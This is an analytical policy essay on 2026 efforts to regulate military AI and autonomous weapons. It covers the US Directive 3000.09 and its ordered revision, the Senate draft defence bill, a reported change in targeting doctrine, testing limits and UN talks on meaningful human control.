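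In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC president renewed a joint call for binding rules on autonomous weapons. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that they warned the world was close to letting machines target humans autonomously, but did not seek a blanket ban. According to UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls*, they saw progress in earlier talks towards defining the human judgement and control that the law requires. They called the review conference planned for that November the "clearest path available" for states to agree to move towards treaty negotiations.

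Rules limited to autonomous weapons would not cover Maven or Lavender as long as a person approves each strike. For such systems, the ICRC relies mainly on existing law. It wants states to conduct a legal review of any AI system that affects how they use weapons, including software that only makes recommendations.

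## The US directive on human judgement and the 2026 order to revise it

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It applies only to weapon systems, so it covers less than the legal reviews the Red Cross wants. The department first issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision.

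### What "appropriate" means

The directive's central rule is that designers must let the people in charge of a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve every strike. If it did, the directive's procedure for officials to approve autonomous weapons would be pointless.

People can exercise this judgement before releasing a weapon, by deciding where it may go, how long it may operate and what it may attack. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. An officer might release a similar drone over a stretch of coast for an hour after establishing that the only radars there belong to enemy air defences. The officer would have exercised judgement even though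 nobody approved the attack itself.

The directive is deliberately vague about how much human judgement it requires. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the US told the United Nations that the right level depends on the setting. An interceptor with ten seconds to act needs different arrangements from a drone searching a town for lorries. But the directive sets no minimum for decision time or information, so it is hard to show that any particular arrangement falls short.

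Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official claimed that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive does not require this, and its definition of autonomous weapons includes those that a person only supervises.

A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a case in which this distinction becomes unclear. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. At 30 kilometres an hour, each tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last position,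 an area of about 314 square kilometres. If the drones search that area for tanks, the operator's selection no longer identifies particular vehicles, though it was sound when the operator made it.

### Testing, senior review and exemptions

Every weapon under the directive must pass a legal review and realistic tests, including tests against an enemy that adapts. Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before forces receive them. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy must approve both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

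A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. This guards against distribution shift. For example, a recognition drone approved for open desert would probably need another review before a commander could use it in a jungle town.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

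- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against objects such as missiles, when attacks come very fast or in large numbers
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming them

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

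A Patriot battery defending a base would fit the second exemption, so a new system with the same automatic mode that contributed to the death of the Navy pilot Nathan White would not need senior approval. The exemption has a good reason, since operators have no time to seek approval when a missile is incoming, but the review takes place years earlier. Examining the Patriot's classification criteria at that stage would not have delayed any of its shots in 2003.

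The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, even if the weapon can do more. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. Used that way, the drones count as semi-autonomous and are exempt from the senior review. A commander who wanted to let them choose targets would first need approval, so the safeguard depends on the commander requesting it.

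The directive requires designers to use data sources that the relevant staff can understand and audit. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, the senior officials must also confirm that somebody is monitoring changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could cause failures. This monitoring might reveal that a drone trained on summer pictures was now receiving pictures of snow. But the monitoring clause applies only to weapons that go through the senior review, and the clause on data sources does not require anyone to audit them.

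Neither clause would have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. The missiles worked as weapons, since they hit a building on the target list. The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, and the planners presumably did not intend to hit a school. But its tests examine how a weapon behaves, so they cannot show that a target database is ten years out of date.

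### Software that only recommends targets

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system. US forces use the Maven Smart System in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), but the directive does not cover it because it is decision support. The directive does cover software inside a weapon that identifies targets, brings them to an operator's attention or ranks them. The same recognition program would therefore have to pass the directive's tests if engineers installed it in an armed drone, but not if it ran on an analyst's computer, even though a wrong label could lead to a strike in either case.

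Commanders who use such software remain bound by the law of war, and their staff must still validate targets. The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, cover all of the department's AI. The traceability principle requires auditable methods and data sources, and the reliability principle requires testing within clearly defined uses throughout a system's life.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included target recognition. According to CNN, US law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the targeting process they may use AI.

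President Biden's 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI* also set policy for AI in national security systems in general. It aimed to protect human rights and safety as well as to promote the technology. President Trump's June 2026 order rescinded it and called for a replacement within 90 days.

### The order of 5 June 2026

The Pentagon had already begun to loosen restrictions on military AI. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). When Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring its models from fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon took what the association calls unprecedented coercive action against the company.

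The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required it to review the directive every year. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires AI to be reliable, robust, controllable and rigorously tested. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including conditions the system was not meant for. The Air Force program that was right only a quarter of the time after a change of sensor would not have met that standard.

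The instructions for the new directive refer to the chain of command and "operational authorities", but not to human judgement. This may be only a difference in emphasis, because the commanders in that chain are people. Still, the Pentagon could comply by naming the person responsible for each weapon without specifying what that person has to know or consider.

A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent Hegseth six questions. He warned that a rushed update could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an accident on an ally's territory could cost the United States the use of bases and airspace there. That would give enemies a reason to cause such accidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by recommendations from decision-support software, which the 2023 version does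 not cover.

Michael Horowitz, whose aircraft-identification experiments tested trust in AI, worked on the 2023 version of the directive as a Pentagon official. He told NOTUS that he was less concerned about an update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should put the human role in decisions about force into law.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a detailed account of the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons, does not mention one. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it, as it reportedly did with its targeting doctrine in April.

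### The Senate committee's draft bill

Five days after Trump's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill. The committee supported wider use of autonomous weapons but wanted to write the directive's review process into law, which would stop the Pentagon from abolishing the process on its own. Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, was among those behind the provisions, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

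The draft is also more specific about "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Arms Control Association, it would require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

A further provision would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, according to NOTUS. This could close much of the gap in the directive, because Maven helps to plan attacks but is not a weapon. But NOTUS points out that the bill does not explain what that judgement would look like, so an officer who approved a list after a glance might still comply.

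The record-keeping rule is more useful. If it covered the target lists that software draws on, investigators of a strike like the one on Minab could quickly see which entry the planners had used, how old it was and whether anyone had opened it. The repository could show whether similar mistakes kept happening. Both would mainly help after a mistake, although an officer who knows that investigators will read the record might be more careful.

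The provisions were not law by 8 December 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its version of the bill by mid-October, while the Senate's was still the committee draft. Both chambers released new versions on 8 December, with differences still to settle (Aviation Week, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*, 2026). The House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has sections on an alternative testing route for selected programmes and on autonomy in uncrewed ships.

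### A reported change in targeting doctrine

The Joint Chiefs of Staff may meanwhile have changed the human role in a strike. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article on the website of the technology company SoftwareSeni, summarises a Bloomberg report of 25 June 2026 about new targeting doctrine that the military approved in April and has not released. In this account, commanders move from initiating strikes to monitoring strikes that AI initiates. They supervise the software's recommendations, watch for civilians and can veto an attack, sometimes within seconds.

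This is a second-hand description of an unpublished text, and it appears to conflict with Hegseth's testimony to senators, quoted by CNN, that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Both could be true if "monitoring" means that a person still has to approve each recommendation. If a strike goes ahead unless someone objects, the software and the weapon together would seem to meet the directive's definition of a supervised autonomous weapon, and they would need the senior review unless an exemption applied.

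Missing information is also more dangerous when an officer has only a veto. An officer who must approve a strike can refuse because the file contains too little information, but one with only a veto needs a reason to object and may not find it in an outdated record.

### Speed and testing

The case for moving faster is strongest for defence against drones. Unidentified drones have flown over US bases, and Hegseth called small drones "the defining threat of our time" in a November memorandum. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth ordered staff to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". According to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force had already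 said that the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy".

Supporters of speed are right that delay can get people killed. If an enemy redesigns its drones every two months and the Pentagon takes a year to approve a defence, that defence will be six versions behind when it arrives. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be outdated within six months. The Pentagon also wants its new Autonomous Warfare Command, which will bring scattered drone programmes together, to begin work by October 2027.

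However, Directive 3000.09 already exempts from senior review supervised weapons that protect bases from fast or massed drone attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for other weapons. The delays Hegseth describes may come from purchasing rules, legal reviews or testing, but they are a weak argument for relaxing the senior review of weapons that search for targets far from any base. His log would also count only one type of mistake. A fair comparison also needs a record of wrongful strikes and near misses, which the Senate's repository would provide.

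Shorter testing makes faults in training data harder to find. Suppose a recognition program wrongly marks one civilian vehicle in every hundred as military. A test with 50 civilian vehicles has about a 60 per cent chance of showing no such error. With 300 vehicles, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Testers would need about 300 vehicles for each type of terrain and weather.

The Pentagon's independent testing office is already stretched. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the office oversaw just 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes for new equipment in February 2026. The 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, while the Senate draft would give it more to do.

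More testing has limits too. Testers found the Patriot's classification errors before 2003, and the Army still went to war without fully correcting them. Testing also cannot find a stale record, because a program that correctly retrieves a wrong entry will pass. Critics of a shorter review are therefore right about badly trained recognition software, but catching the error at Minab required someone to check the target, which the directive has never covered.

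### "Meaningful human control" and the UN talks

Many campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions in June, draws on more than a decade of work on the consequences of losing such control over decisions about force. "Control" seems to require more than "judgment". The officer who releases a radar-hunting drone has used judgement, but may have little control an hour later if the drone cannot receive an order to stop.

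Just Security considers the two phrases equally ambiguous, and neither explicitly requires accurate data. The planners of the Minab strike had complete control over where the missiles went, but they were wrong about the building. One could argue that control is not "meaningful" without accurate information, and a treaty could define it that way, but states have not agreed on any definition.

Governments first discussed autonomous weapons in 2013 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a group of government experts has met on the subject since. In 2023 the United Nations set 2026 as the target for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. States missed that target, but in November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to start drafting rules. They have not yet decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty.

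The delegates can still decide what human control must include, so they could require accurate and recent information about targets. But their talks are about autonomous weapons, so the rules would again not cover decision-support software. The June discussions covered military AI in general, including software that helps decide whom to target.

### Which wording requires someone to check the data

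| Wording | What it requires | Would someone have to check a target's record before a strike? |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (2023 directive) | Weapons that allow people to exercise judgement | No |
| Data clauses in the same directive | Data sources that staff can audit; monitoring of data inputs for some autonomous weapons | No |
| "Traceable" AI (2020 principles) | Methods and data sources that staff can audit | No |
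| NSPM-11 | Tested, reliable and controllable AI | No |
| Senate committee draft | Human judgement in planning; records of target data and logic | Not expressly |
| "Meaningful human control" | Not agreed | Only if states define it that way |

The treaty duty to do everything feasible to verify a target comes closer than any of these, but it leaves the method to the attacker. A short, more specific rule could require a named person, before a planned strike on a building, to confirm the building's present use from a source other than the target database and record the date of that source. Congress could add this rule to the defence bill. The Pentagon could add it to Directive 3000.09 only by extending the directive beyond weapon systems, so the rules for developing and vetting targets may be a better place for it.
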